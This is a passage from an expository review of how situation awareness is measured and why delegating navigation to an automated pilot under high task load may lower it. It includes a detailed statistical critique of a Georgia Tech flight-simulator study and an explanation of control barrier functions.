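If probe questions measure something that matters for the job, people with higher scores should usually perform better. Endsley reported average correlations with performance of 0.46 for SAGAT, 0.41 for SPAM and 0.53 for questions asked at the end of a trial. She included only correlations that were positive and at least marginally significant, because not all awareness is relevant to every measure of performance.

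Bakdash and colleagues object that this rule guarantees a high average. With 24 participants, a correlation has to be at least about 0.34 to be significant in a one-tailed test, or about 0.27 to be marginally significant, so no value below about 0.27 from a study of that size can enter the average. They reanalysed 38 of the 46 papers using all 241 correlations they reported, and the average fell from 0.46 to 0.29. The share of the variation in performance that awareness scores account for, which is the square of the correlation, fell from 21 percent to 8 percent. Even 0.29 may be too high, because 14 of the papers left out a total of 139 other results or described them only as non-significant.

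A later meta-analysis by Bakdash and others, *The Validity of Situation Awareness for Performance* (2022), covered 678 correlations between situation awareness and performance from 77 papers. The average was 0.26, and individual correlations could plausibly range from −0.15 to 0.60. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), which pooled 87 studies, also found a moderate positive association with task performance. On average, better awareness goes with better performance, but in any particular task the relationship could be strong, absent or slightly negative.

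If the automated pilot keeps even an unaware analyst out of enemy rings, a perfect measure of awareness would be almost unrelated to damage. A weak correlation between probe scores and damage therefore does not show that the probe questions fail to measure awareness. But researchers cannot use a fall in probe scores to predict a worse mission, and have to measure damage and duration directly.

### Is situation awareness a circular label?

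A good measure of situation awareness can correlate only weakly with performance. But if strong correlations count in favour of the concept and weak ones show only that awareness was irrelevant to the task, no result can count against it. John Flach warned in the 1990s that the concept may be circular, and Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel later argued that its supposed link to performance may be unfalsifiable.

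The charge of circularity applies most clearly when accident investigators infer a "loss of situation awareness" from an accident and then say that loss caused the accident. According to *Measuring Situation Awareness*, Dekker has also warned that investigators can use the phrase to blame operators. Sarter and Woods made the related complaint that situation awareness is "just a label" for various mental activities.

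In a 2008 paper, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens defended situation awareness, workload and trust in automation as viable constructs with empirical support. Probe questions support this position because the experimenter can score the answers without knowing how the mission ended. An analyst may answer badly in a mission without damage, or answer well just before the aircraft enters a ring. A researcher can also predict that automation will lower scores and be wrong. The charge of circularity is therefore convincing when researchers infer awareness from outcomes, but much less so when they run a well-designed probe study.

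Researchers also have to say in advance which knowledge should matter for which outcome if they are to answer the criticism that the link to performance cannot be falsified. They might predict, for example, that analysts who know where the nearest ring is will take less damage after the automated pilot fails than analysts who don't, and that knowledge of fishing boats will make no difference. The first prediction fails if analysts who know the ring's location take just as much damage as those who don't. If researchers instead decide which correlations are relevant after seeing which are significant, almost no result can count against the link.

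The complaint that "situation awareness" is only a label is partly right. A probe score of 70 percent summarizes answers to questions that someone chose, and it means little unless the reader knows what those questions were. It does not identify a mental process that has gone well or badly.

### Self-ratings

A researcher who wants to avoid writing questions can ask operators how aware they felt. The best-known questionnaire is the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), which operators fill in after the task. Its usual ten-item version has three ratings of how much attention the situation demanded (D), four of how much attention the operator could supply (S) and three of how well the operator understood what was going on (U). The score is

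SART = U + S − D

where each letter stands for the sum of its ratings. Nobody checks the ratings against the true state of the situation. Most of the studies covered in *Measuring Situation Awareness* found no significant correlation between SART and probe scores. Endsley's explanation is that self-ratings reflect workload and confidence more than knowledge.

*Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) shows how the formula can mislead. Eighteen participants monitored an automated car or drone while up to three other vehicles converged on it. They watched the scene on screens, wore a vest that vibrated to indicate where the hazards were, or did both. The screens were off when participants used the vest alone.

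In the drone scenarios, the average SART score was 16.0 with screens alone and 21.5 with the vest alone, when participants could see nothing. Most of the increase came from lower ratings of demand. The average demand rating fell from 5.76 to 4.67, which added 3.3 points because the score includes three demand items. Better ratings of understanding added 2.0 points, and higher ratings of supply added 0.3. Participants may also have been more aware with the vest, because it pointed directly to the hazards and they no longer had to scan several camera views. But across the car and drone scenarios together, the difference in understanding between the vest alone and the screens alone was not statistically significant.

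The comparison between cars and drones is even more relevant to high task load. With screens alone, the score was 5.3 points lower for drones, which could approach from 14 positions instead of eight. Higher demand lowered the score by 5.6 points and poorer understanding lowered it by 2.1, while greater supply raised it by 2.4. The increase in demand was enough to account for the whole fall. Demand ratings also rose with NASA-TLX workload in all six conditions, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.90. Because higher demand lowers the SART score, a study that used SART to test whether high task load lowers awareness would find that it does almost by definition.

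Participants in the experiment also reported the number, location and order of the hazards to the experimenter. The experimenters could have scored these reports like answers to post-trial questions, but Wang and colleagues give no accuracy figures. Their results show how aware and how burdened participants felt, but not whether they knew where the hazards were.

In *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance*, a German study of remote assistance for automated vehicles, Schrank, Walocha and colleagues (2023) tested 34 people with engineering qualifications and concluded that they obtained sufficient situation awareness even while doing a secondary memory task. Their hypothesis about awareness concerned participants' own ratings, so the conclusion is about how well participants thought they understood the situation.

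Self-ratings are most useful alongside probe questions, because researchers can identify analysts who feel sure but are wrong only by comparing confidence with accuracy. These analysts will not look at the map or slow the mission down, as they could if they knew they had lost track of the rings.

### Eye movements and physiological signals

Eye tracking avoids both interruptions and self-reports. De Winter and colleagues propose measuring awareness by relating where operators look to what is happening in the task at that moment. For the surveillance analyst, this might mean counting how often he or she looked at an enemy ring while it was moving across the planned route. De Winter and colleagues conclude that eye-based measures of awareness predict performance and reduce the need for tests that interrupt the task.

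Eye tracking is best suited to measuring perception, the first level of awareness, because people can look at something without understanding it. For example, an analyst may look straight at the aircraft's symbol and not realise that the automated pilot has left the search pattern. Eye tracking also agrees only loosely with freeze probes. *Measuring Situation Awareness* reports that, of ten studies that compared it with SAGAT or a variant, four found a significant correlation for at least one eye measure. This could mean that eye tracking misses comprehension and projection, that freeze probes miss information people use without memorising it, or both.

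Another approach is to train a statistical model to predict probe scores from bodily signals. *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* used six kinds of sensor, which recorded brain activity, blood oxygen in the brain, eye movements, heartbeat, breathing and skin conductance in 31 participants. The researchers judged the models by Q², which compares the errors on data withheld from training with the errors from always predicting the average score:

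Q² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average)

Q² is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for a model that does no better than predicting the average every time. For total awareness, a model that drew directly on all the sensors reached 0.36, and one that combined separate predictions from brain activity and eye movements reached 0.48. When the researchers shuffled the scores so that they no longer matched the signals, Q² fell below zero, so the signals contained some information about awareness. Even at 0.48, the typical error is √(1 − 0.48), or 72 percent, of the error from predicting the average every time.

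The models might do worse with a new operator, because the training data included other trials from the same people whose scores they predicted. To reduce noise, the researchers also averaged each score with those from the trials just before and after it. Some of the answers behind a withheld score therefore contributed to scores in the training data, which probably made the predictions look more accurate than they were.

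A model trained on freeze-probe answers can estimate awareness when pausing the task would be dangerous, but it cannot establish whether freeze probes are valid. If those answers partly measure memory, the model's predictions will too.

### Checks for a reported drop in awareness

Suppose that in an experiment, correct answers fell from 80 to 60 percent when an automated pilot took over navigation. A reader can check five things before concluding that delegation lowered awareness.

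- Were the questions the same in each condition? If not, the second set may have been harder. The piloting study with the physiological sensors adjusted for this by subtracting from each answer the proportion of participants who got that question right. A correct answer to a question that 90 percent answered correctly earned 0.1 points, and a wrong answer cost 0.9.
- How often would a guess be right? After correction for guessing, a fall from 80 to 60 percent means a fall in knowledge from 60 to 20 percent on yes-or-no questions, but from 73 to 47 percent on questions with four options.
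- How many questions did each person answer? With two groups of 30 people and one question each, the standard error of the difference is about 12 percentage points, so a fall of 20 points could be due to chance.
- When did the questions come? Participants may have been able to predict them, postpone them or forget the answers, and any of these may have been easier in one condition than in the other. A busier scenario, for instance, gives people more to forget before a question at the end.
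- Did the questions concern the task that the operator delegated? If analysts know less about the rings that the automated pilot is avoiding, they may have sensibly shifted their attention to the ships, and the loss will matter mainly if they have to take over. If they also know less about the ships they are supposed to classify, delegation has not given them the extra attention for that work that it was meant to free.

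## The flight-simulator experiment in which awareness fell under high task load

In 2024, Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues published several papers on the Georgia Tech flight-simulator experiment, two of which report results on situation awareness. *Run Time Assurance and Human AI Fluency* covers four versions of the automated pilot, which the researchers call behaviours. *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews* compares two of them and gives the figures for the fall in situation awareness. Under high task load, 70.3 percent of participants answered a question about the situation correctly when they had to steer around enemy ships themselves, compared with 44.4 percent when the automated pilot avoided the ships for them.

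### Participants and scenarios

Thirty people completed the experiment, but the researchers excluded three whose data were incomplete. Of the 27 who remained, 22 had no flight experience and 21 had no experience with AI. The mean age was 23, and each participant received $50 for two and a half hours. They sat in a mock-up cabin with a projected view of the coast off San Diego and worked with a mouse on a 20-inch display.

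Agbeyibor and colleagues told participants that the military had lost satellite control of its remotely piloted aircraft and was putting newly recruited analysts aboard autonomous ones. Participants had to classify every ship while minimizing both the time taken and flight over armed enemy ships. These aims conflict because a detour around a ship takes time.

The high-task-load scenarios had twice as many ships, moving at 15 knots instead of 5, and a more complex search pattern. Because the number of ships, their speed and the search pattern all changed together, the experiment cannot separate their effects.

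Every participant flew with all four behaviours at both levels of task load, for eight trials each and 216 in all. The researchers varied the order with a balanced Latin square, a set of eight sequences in which each scenario appears once in every position and directly follows every other scenario once. The high-load trial with Waypoint comes before the high-load trial with Collision Avoidance in four of the sequences that Agbeyibor and colleagues list, and after it in the other four. Practice and fatigue should therefore have affected the two trials about equally, though not exactly, because 27 participants cannot be divided evenly among eight sequences.

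After each trial, participants rated their workload and answered one question about the situation.

### What each behaviour left to the analyst

With the Waypoint behaviour, the automated pilot flies the search pattern, and the analyst can click on the map at any time to send the aircraft somewhere else. The automated pilot always follows these commands. It will fly through an enemy ring if the pattern leads there, so the analyst has to look out for rings and steer around them.

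With the Collaborative behaviour, a click only requests that the automated pilot fly to a point. The pilot either does so or displays an alert and continues its pattern. Agbeyibor and colleagues write that the pilot processes the request and complies when able. However, in the documentation for *ONR-ISR*, the public version of the simulator, Agbeyibor, Kolb and colleagues write that this behaviour "randomly rejects user waypoints". If the experiment used the same code, the refusals that annoyed participants were random, so there was no reason for them that anyone could have explained.

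The Collision Avoidance behaviour steers the aircraft around enemy rings without an instruction from the analyst, and marks the planned detour on the map with a trail of green dots. The analyst can still choose the destination.

Under Search Optimization, the analyst can ask for a better search pattern and accept the suggestion, reject it or ask for another. The public version picks these suggestions at random too. The automated pilot does not avoid rings in this mode, and participants told Agbeyibor and colleagues that they would have liked the suggested patterns to avoid them.

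The researchers number the behaviours from 0 (Waypoint) to 3 (Search Optimization), but the numbers do not form a scale of increasing automation. Analysts have more to do with Search Optimization than with Collision Avoidance, because they must again keep out of the rings themselves. Lower awareness with Collision Avoidance than with Search Optimization would therefore not show that adding more automation restored awareness.

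### How a control barrier function steers around an enemy ring

The Collision Avoidance behaviour combined A* with a control barrier function. A* is a standard algorithm that searches a grid for the shortest route around blocked squares. A control barrier function is a mathematical constraint that changes steering commands just enough to keep a vehicle out of a forbidden region.

For each enemy ship, the software calculates a safety margin

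h = d² − D²

where d is the distance from the aircraft to the ship and D is the radius of the ship's ring. The margin is positive outside the ring, zero on its edge and negative inside. The software then requires that

rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)

where α is a function that the designer chooses, with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice is α(h) = γh, with γ a positive constant. The margin may then shrink quickly while it is large but must shrink more and more slowly as it approaches zero. It can fall no faster than an exponential curve, which never reaches zero, so an aircraft that starts outside the ring stays outside.

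Many steering commands may satisfy this condition. The software picks the one closest to what the aircraft would have done anyway. If û is the command that would take the aircraft straight to its waypoint, the software looks for the command u that

minimises ‖u − û‖², subject to the condition on h for every enemy ship.

This optimisation problem is a quadratic program, which the software solves repeatedly during the flight. When no ring is near, the barrier function has no effect, so the best u is û.

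Suppose the aircraft flies at 3 km per minute, the ring has a radius of 8 km, the ship is stationary and γ is 0.5 per minute. If the aircraft is approaching the ship at c km per minute, h changes at a rate of −2dc, so the condition becomes

c ≤ γ(d² − D²) / (2d)

At 16 km from the ship the limit is 3 km per minute, so the aircraft can fly straight at the ship until it reaches that distance. At 10 km the limit is 0.9 km per minute, so an aircraft that keeps its speed must head at least 73 degrees away from the direct line. At the edge of the ring the limit is zero, and the aircraft has to fly around it. Halving γ would make the software intervene from about 26 km instead of 16, which would leave more room to turn but lengthen the detour.

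### Why the barrier function can fail

The guarantee holds only if the quadratic program always has a solution. Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, argues that designers of such systems often assume this instead of proving it. In Kim's terms, a function such as the distance formula above is a candidate barrier function. It becomes valid only when someone shows that the vehicle can physically carry out a permitted command in every state the function classifies as safe.

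Momentum is one reason a candidate may not be valid. Kim's simplest case is an object moving towards a wall with limited braking power. At speed v and maximum deceleration a, it needs at least v²/(2a) of distance to stop. An aircraft flying at 50 metres per second that can slow down by 2 metres per second every second needs 625 metres. If it can only brake and is 400 metres from the wall, it has not hit anything yet, but no command can stop it in time.

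Moving obstacles add another difficulty because the safety margin can shrink even when the aircraft isn't moving toward them. Kim notes that any safety guarantee then depends on assumptions about the obstacles, such as a maximum speed. Agbeyibor and colleagues list the ships' positions and ring sizes as inputs to their controller, but not the ships' speeds. If the software treated each ship as stationary, it would have let the aircraft come too close to approaching ships.

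The failures that Agbeyibor and colleagues describe came from having many ships at once. Suppose two enemy ships with 8 km rings approach each other at 15 knots, or about 0.46 km per minute, with the aircraft halfway between them, and the software allows for their movement, with γ still at 0.5. Once the aircraft is less than about 1 km outside each ring, the conditions require it to retreat from both ships. Retreating from one means approaching the other, so the quadratic program has no solution.

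The aircraft in this example still has time to fly out sideways, because the gap between the rings is 2 km wide and will take about two minutes to close. An analyst who noticed the problem could send the aircraft to a safe point even though the software had found no solution.

*Least Restrictive Hyperplane Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a case in which the barrier function for each of two obstacles classifies a vehicle as safe, but no single command is safe for both. The paper proposes planning as if only part of the vehicle's acceleration were available in each direction. For two obstacles at right angles to each other, that fraction is 1/√2, or about 71 percent. The drawback is that the vehicle has to behave more cautiously.

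Software can also check whether a solution exists before it tries to find the best one. *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (2026) gives a small calculation for this check and suggests reacting to obstacles earlier or flying more slowly to make failures less likely. When no solution exists, a drone can switch to a fallback command, but the guarantee does not cover that command. The method would therefore have allowed a warning in the Georgia Tech simulator.

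Barrier functions can work on a real aircraft. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a version on a modified F-16 in fourteen scenarios over five flights. It kept the aircraft within its limits on g-force, altitude and position even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. A state counts as safe in their system only if the aircraft could still complete a backup manoeuvre, such as returning to level flight, without breaking a limit, so there is always a permitted command. But the flights did not include a crowd of moving ships, so they do not show that the method would have prevented the Georgia Tech failures.

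### Awareness under the four behaviours

Across all behaviours, the average pass rate on the awareness question was 0.79 under low task load and 0.61 under high task load, or about 85 and 66 correct answers out of 108 each. Agbeyibor and colleagues report a chi-square of 6.79 for this difference (p = 0.009). The test treats the 216 answers as independent, although each participant gave eight of them.

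Part of the fall in awareness may come from the scoring. Agbeyibor and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it was within one of the true number of ships, which is harder to achieve when there are twice as many ships to count. The high-load trials also lasted longer, so participants had more to remember until the question at the end.

Under high task load, 70.3 percent of participants passed with Waypoint and 44.4 percent passed with Collision Avoidance (consistent with 19 and 12 of 27 people). Under low task load, awareness was the same with both behaviours. Agbeyibor and colleagues also found no meaningful fall in awareness from low to high task load when participants used Waypoint.

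Search Optimization had the highest pass rate under high task load, and Collaborative had the highest under low task load. The papers' text does not give exact rates for these two behaviours, but the totals limit the possible values. If 66 participants passed under high task load, and 31 of those passes came from Waypoint and Collision Avoidance, the other two behaviours had 35 between them. Search Optimization must have had at least 20 of these to have the highest rate.

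| Behaviour | Who decides where the aircraft flies | Who must keep it out of enemy rings | Passed under high task load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waypoint | Analyst | Analyst | 19 of 27 |
| Collaborative | Analyst and automated pilot | Analyst | At most about 15 of 27 |
| Collision Avoidance | Analyst | Analyst and automated pilot | 12 of 27 |
| Search Optimization | Analyst, who can ask for suggestions | Analyst | At least about 20 of 27 |

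The Collaborative result complicates the explanation that awareness falls when analysts delegate the avoidance of enemy ships. They did not delegate it under this behaviour, yet they seem to have done worse than with Waypoint. Collaborative had the most passes under low task load, which means at least 22, so the number of passes fell by at least seven as task load rose. That drop is at least as large as the gap between Waypoint and Collision Avoidance. Frustration with the refusals may have distracted participants, or the questions may have been harder.

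In a talk on the experiment, Agbeyibor and colleagues conclude that requiring people to review and approve the automated pilot's decisions gave higher awareness. The evidence for this is limited to high task load, and *Run Time Assurance and Human AI Fluency* reports that there was no corresponding result under low task load. Participants had to ask for a suggestion before they could review it. The paper reports how many waypoints they set but not how often they asked for suggestions, so the high score may have little to do with approval.

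### Workload, gaze and activity

Raising the task load increased the workload participants reported. On scales from 0 to 100, Agbeyibor and colleagues report that ratings of mental demand rose by 9.9 points from low to high task load, temporal demand by 7.0, effort by 11.5 and frustration by 13.1. Participants' ratings of their own performance fell by 16.4 points. Physical demand rose by only 1.7 points, which is unsurprising because participants worked with a mouse.

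The behaviours made much less difference to workload. Mental demand was lowest on average with Collision Avoidance, but the differences between behaviours in mental demand, temporal demand and effort were not statistically significant. Frustration did differ (p = 0.0005) and was highest with Collaborative. Letting the automation avoid enemy ships therefore did not measurably reduce effort, although an experiment with 27 people could have missed a small reduction. Heart rate variability, which the researchers recorded as a physical sign of workload, had no clear relationship with task load or behaviour.

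Eye trackers recorded whether participants were looking at the display, out of the window or elsewhere in the cabin. Agbeyibor and colleagues found that people looked at the display more under high task load (p = 0.023), but just as much with Collision Avoidance as with Waypoint. Maps of where they looked on the display showed no significant trends. In a later talk, the researchers describe operators using Collision Avoidance as "less engaged". If so, these operators still looked at the display as much, but they may have looked at the map without thinking about the rings, which this analysis could not detect.

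Participants also kept giving instructions. On average they set the most waypoints with Collaborative and the fewest with Waypoint and Search Optimization, with Collision Avoidance in between. The differences between behaviours narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051). The low number for Waypoint is a little surprising, since participants using it had to set a new waypoint whenever the search pattern led into a ring. Participants using Collision Avoidance may have set more waypoints because they did not have to work out a safe path first.

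### Damage, duration and unannounced failures

Under low task load, the aircraft took almost no damage with either Waypoint or Collision Avoidance. Under high task load, damage rose with Waypoint but stayed low in most trials with Collision Avoidance. Agbeyibor and colleagues also found that missions took longer with Collision Avoidance.

Collision Avoidance protected the aircraft well in a typical trial, but the exceptions were serious. Agbeyibor and colleagues write that the quadratic program failed "in a few instances" under high task load. They attribute five outliers in their plot of damage to such failures, which is nearly one in five of the 27 trials. They left another five points off the plot because these were more than two standard deviations from the mean, and this omission makes Collision Avoidance look more reliable than it was.

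The software failed without warning, so the aircraft took damage unless participants noticed and steered it away. Agbeyibor and colleagues interpret the damage as a sign that participants relied too much on the automated pilot. The damage shows that some participants missed a failure or reacted too late, but not how many noticed one in time, because a successful rescue leaves little or no damage. To calculate the proportion of failures that participants caught, the researchers would have to count every failure in the software's records.

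The papers do not report whether the people who missed failures were the same ones who answered the awareness question wrongly. Agbeyibor and colleagues looked for a relationship between awareness and mission results by adding up each participant's scores over all eight trials. They found no remarkable trends and no statistically significant relationship with duration or damage. Their discussion nevertheless mentions a general positive trend between performance and "fluency", a broad term for the quality of teamwork that includes trust, workload and awareness.

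The lack of a link is weak evidence about whether awareness matters. With 27 people, a true correlation of 0.26, the average in the larger meta-analysis by Bakdash and others, would reach statistical significance only about one time in four. The actual chance is lower, because eight pass-or-fail questions measure a person's awareness very roughly. If a person's true pass rate is 0.7, chance alone gives the score a standard deviation of 0.16.

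It is also somewhat unclear how the researchers did this analysis. They report a correlation of 0.37 between mental demand and total mission duration, with p below 0.001, but among 27 people a correlation of that size would have a p value of about 0.06. The reported p value would make sense if they had used individual trials instead of each participant's total. In that case, the correlation may arise partly because high-load trials were both longer and more demanding.

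### How firm the 26-point difference is

With 27 people in each condition, both pass rates are uncertain. The 95 percent Wilson confidence interval runs from about 52 to 84 percent for Waypoint and from about 28 to 63 percent for Collision Avoidance. The overlap does not rule out a real difference, but it means the difference could be far from 26 points.

A chi-square test that treated the two sets of answers as coming from separate groups of people would give a statistic of 3.7 and a p value of about 0.054. Agbeyibor and colleagues report p = 0.014. They used generalized linear models and mixed-effects models, which can account for some participants being better than others at answering questions, but they do not specify which model produced this p value.

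The natural check is McNemar's test, which compares answers from the same people and uses only those who passed in one condition and failed in the other. The papers do not report how many people passed in both conditions, which the test requires, but the totals limit the possible results. The exact p value could range from 0.016, if seven participants passed only with Waypoint and none only with Collision Avoidance, to 0.21, if fifteen passed only with Waypoint and eight only with Collision Avoidance. It is below 0.05 only if at most one participant passed only with Collision Avoidance.

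The researchers also made more than one comparison. Comparing each of the other three behaviours with Waypoint at two levels of task load gives six tests. If no behaviour had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p value of 0.014 or lower would be about 8 percent. The other difference they report, between Search Optimization and Waypoint under low task load, has a p value of 0.0499 and would not remain significant after any correction for multiple tests.

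Agbeyibor and colleagues present both results as interactions between task load and behaviour. An interaction would mean that the effect of Collision Avoidance on awareness depended on task load. A significant difference at high task load but not at low task load does not establish an interaction, because the two differences may not differ significantly from each other. A direct test would compare the gap between Waypoint and Collision Avoidance at low and high task load.

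### Different questions in different conditions

Participants answered different questions in different conditions, which makes the statistical doubts matter more. Agbeyibor and colleagues give one example question for each combination of behaviour and task load.

| Task load | Waypoint | Collision Avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Low | How many purple targets appeared? | How many red boats had large rings? |
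| High | How many red targets appeared? | Which quadrant of the search area had the fewest ships? |

Awareness was the same with both behaviours under low task load but differed between them under high task load. Both example questions for low task load are answered with a number. For high task load, one is answered with a number and the other with a part of the map.

The questions may not always have gone with these conditions. Agbeyibor and colleagues call them examples, and write in *Run Time Assurance and Human AI Fluency* that they used "one question out of a bank of questions" after each scenario. They do not explain how they chose it. If they drew questions at random for each participant, differences in difficulty would mostly add noise. If every participant got the quadrant question after the high-load Collision Avoidance trial, nobody can separate the effect of the automated pilot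 from the effect of the question.

Guessing does not explain the difference, because correcting for it widens the gap from 26 to 32 percentage points. After the correction, 44.4 percent correct on a question with four options corresponds to about 26 percent who knew the answer, and 70.3 percent correct on a ship count to about 58 percent.

The quadrant question may simply be harder. Ships move between quadrants during the scenario, so the right answer at the end may differ from the one a few minutes earlier. There may also be more than one right answer. If twenty ships are scattered at random over four quadrants, two or more quadrants will tie for the fewest ships about 22 percent of the time.

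The questions also differ in how closely they relate to the work. An analyst using Waypoint has to steer around red ships, so the example question for Waypoint asks about something participants had a strong reason to watch. The emptiest quadrant matters little for avoiding enemy ships, whether a person or the automated pilot is steering, so a poor answer about it is weak evidence that participants lost track of the rings because the automated pilot was handling them.

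If each condition had its own question, a difference in difficulty between the questions could explain the whole fall, without any effect of automation. This would happen if, under any behaviour, about 70 percent of people answered the red-ship question correctly and about 44 percent answered the quadrant question correctly. If the quadrant question was instead the easier one, the true fall would be larger than 26 points. The published results do not distinguish between these possibilities.

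The researchers may be able to settle part of this from their existing records by checking which question each participant received and comparing only answers to the same question. Otherwise, a new experiment could ask both questions under both behaviours. With separate groups and one scored question per person, it would need about 56 people per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a true fall from 70 to 44 percent.

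## Why delegating navigation under high task load could lower awareness

The questions asked in the Georgia Tech experiment may explain some or all of the 26-point fall in awareness, but earlier research on attention and automation also gives reasons to expect such a fall. The argument has five premises and a conclusion.

1. Attention is limited.
2. High task load uses it up.
3. Delegating navigation removes the need to keep track of what navigation required.
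4. Operators move their attention to tasks that only they can do.
5. Watching a process builds weaker knowledge of it than acting on it.
6. Therefore, awareness of facts related to navigation falls most when task load and delegation are both high.

When operators delegate navigation under high load, the extra fall in awareness comes from what they choose to stop paying attention to, which is likely to be whatever the automated pilot seems to be handling. Learning less by watching than by acting would not explain this extra fall on its own, because it would lower awareness even in a quiet scenario. High load could also leave less attention for everything, but that alone would lower awareness no matter who steered.

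### Does high task load use up attention?

*Situational Awareness in the Commercial Aircraft Cockpit* argues that pilots need active attention and inference to know what is going on, which takes significant mental resources. Nobody can maintain perfect vigilance, according to *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, a commentary on research in psychology and neuroscience. Hinss, Brock and Roy (2022), in *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction*, review experiments in which attention declined after as little as 20 minutes of driving. In one 35-minute experiment, people became worse at directing their attention deliberately, but sudden events captured it as well as before. An alarm might therefore still get a tired analyst's attention, but the Georgia Tech software failed without one, so the analyst had to look for the problem.

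Young and Stanton propose in *Attention and automation* that a person's attention capacity shrinks when mental workload falls, rather than staying fixed. If they are right, handing over navigation may not free any attention for other work. But their theory predicts the greatest harm when operators have too little to do, whereas the Georgia Tech researchers found no difference in awareness between Waypoint and Collision Avoidance under low task load.

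Reports from working pilots support the premise about task load. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) describes Jones and Endsley's analysis of 143 aviation incidents from 1986 to 1992. The most common error of awareness was failure to monitor, most often because of distraction by another task. Over-reliance on automation was a separate, less common reason. Pilots may, however, find it easier to report distraction than excessive trust in automation.

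A single absorbing task can be enough to lower awareness. In 1972, the three crew members of an Eastern Air Lines jet near Miami were so occupied with a broken light bulb that they did not notice the aircraft losing altitude, and it crashed.

Delegating navigation could lower awareness if high task load makes attention scarce enough that operators have to give something up, even if the load does not use up their attention. The best objection is that busy people can try harder. Participants using Waypoint in the Georgia Tech simulator showed no meaningful fall in awareness when the number of ships doubled, so the high task load had evidently not used up their attention.

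### What operators do with the attention they save

When the automated pilot avoids the rings, analysts can go for long periods without making a decision that depends on them. They still need to know about the rings, however, because the software can fail. Watching for failures also takes effort. Grier (2003), like Hart, disputes the traditional view that vigilance tasks are tedious but undemanding. In laboratory versions of these tasks, only 2 to 5 percent of events are signals that the person has to catch, and the proportion may be even lower in real work. The paper on commercial cockpits similarly argues that automation has left pilots with less to do but more need for the discipline to oversee what they have handed over. The premise about delegation is therefore too strong, because delegation removes the regular occasions for checking the rings but not the reason to check them.

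Many of the Georgia Tech participants told Agbeyibor and colleagues that Collision Avoidance let them delegate navigation while they did the classification work that only a human could do. This is what the argument predicts, although people don't always describe their own attention accurately.

Better evidence comes from Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. Forty people flew four 30-minute sessions in a computer flight simulation. They kept a marker on target and managed fuel by hand while automation monitored for system malfunctions. Participants were supposed to catch the malfunctions the automation missed. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between the two every ten minutes for others.

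When other tasks competed for their attention, participants whose automation had constant reliability became substantially worse at detecting its failures after about 20 minutes than those whose automation alternated in reliability. When monitoring was their only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, regardless of the automation's reliability. Boredom or blind trust should have caused misses in that condition too.

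This is the strongest evidence that operators shift their attention, but it is indirect because the researchers counted missed failures and did not ask what participants knew about the situation. An operator may know the state of a system well and still be slow to spot a fault.

In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explain complacency, the tendency to monitor automation too little, mainly in terms of attention. They argue that it appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one, and that it affects experts as well as beginners. Practice alone does not cure it. Each uneventful period also makes the next check seem less worthwhile, so operators can gradually come to check very little without deciding to.

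People also delegate more readily when they are busy. In an experiment by Victor Riley that Gawron summarises, students sorted characters into letters and numbers while keeping a marker on a target, and could hand the sorting to automation. The share of students who did so rose from 35 percent under normal conditions to 50 percent under high workload, and did not fall after the automation failed. In a follow-up with pilots, a third kept using the automation throughout its failure. Even under high workload, half the students preferred to sort the characters themselves, so people differ widely in what they will delegate.

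The attention that operators save by delegating may drift to unrelated thoughts, often without their noticing. Gouraud (2017) argues that people who rely on very dependable automation put less effort into monitoring it, which makes this mind wandering more likely. An analyst whose mind wandered would know less about the rings without learning any more about the ships. Mind wandering is less likely under high task load, when the analyst has to attend to the ships.

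### Endsley and Kiris on acting and watching

The main evidence that watching builds weaker knowledge comes from "The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation" (Endsley and Esin Kiris, 1995). Participants made navigation decisions for a car with the help of an expert system, software that recommends decisions in a specialised field. The experiment compared five levels of control: participants decided without help, received recommendations, approved the system's choice, had a chance to veto it, or left every decision to the system.

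Endsley and Kiris measured awareness with probe questions, then timed participants' decisions after the expert system failed. Awareness was lower with automation, and low awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. Full automation caused more problems than partial automation, which caused more than manual operation.

The fall in awareness was mainly in comprehension. Participants using the automation still knew the basic facts about the situation but understood less well what those facts meant for their goals. This suggests that they had not simply stopped looking at the display, which should have left them knowing fewer of the facts. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing of information.

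A person choosing a route has to compare the options and relate each fact to the destination, while someone watching the software choose only has to check that the result looks reasonable. For example, an analyst steering by waypoint has to work out which side of a ring is clear and whether the gap will still be open when the aircraft arrives. With Collision Avoidance, the analyst sees a trail of green dots curving around the ring and can follow it without asking why it curves that way.

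The link between awareness and decision time does not prove that low awareness caused the delay. People who let the system decide also had less practice at deciding, and practice alone could have made the others faster. Endsley and Kiris also did not vary task load, so their experiment supports the premise that people are less aware when they watch than when they act, but it does not test whether awareness falls more when people are busy.

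A later experiment suggests the opposite. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and David Kaber automated different parts of a dynamic control task. Awareness was higher and workload lower when the computer selected which option to carry out. But when the computer also carried out the actions, people recovered less well after the automation failed.

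The two results are compatible if awareness depends on how much the operator's remaining work uses the same facts as the automated work. An operator who no longer has to choose between options may use the time to watch the process, and will learn more about it if the rest of the job depends on it. The surveillance analyst's remaining work only sometimes does. The analyst needs some knowledge of the ring to classify a ship close to an enemy, because the aircraft has to approach, but not to classify a fishing boat on the other side of the map.

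An experimenter could test participants in pairs to isolate the effect of making the navigation decisions. One participant would steer by waypoint, and the other would watch a recording of that flight on the same display. Both would answer the same questions at the same pauses. Since the ships, route and information would be identical, any difference in scores would come from having made the decisions.

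### Why looking at a display is not enough

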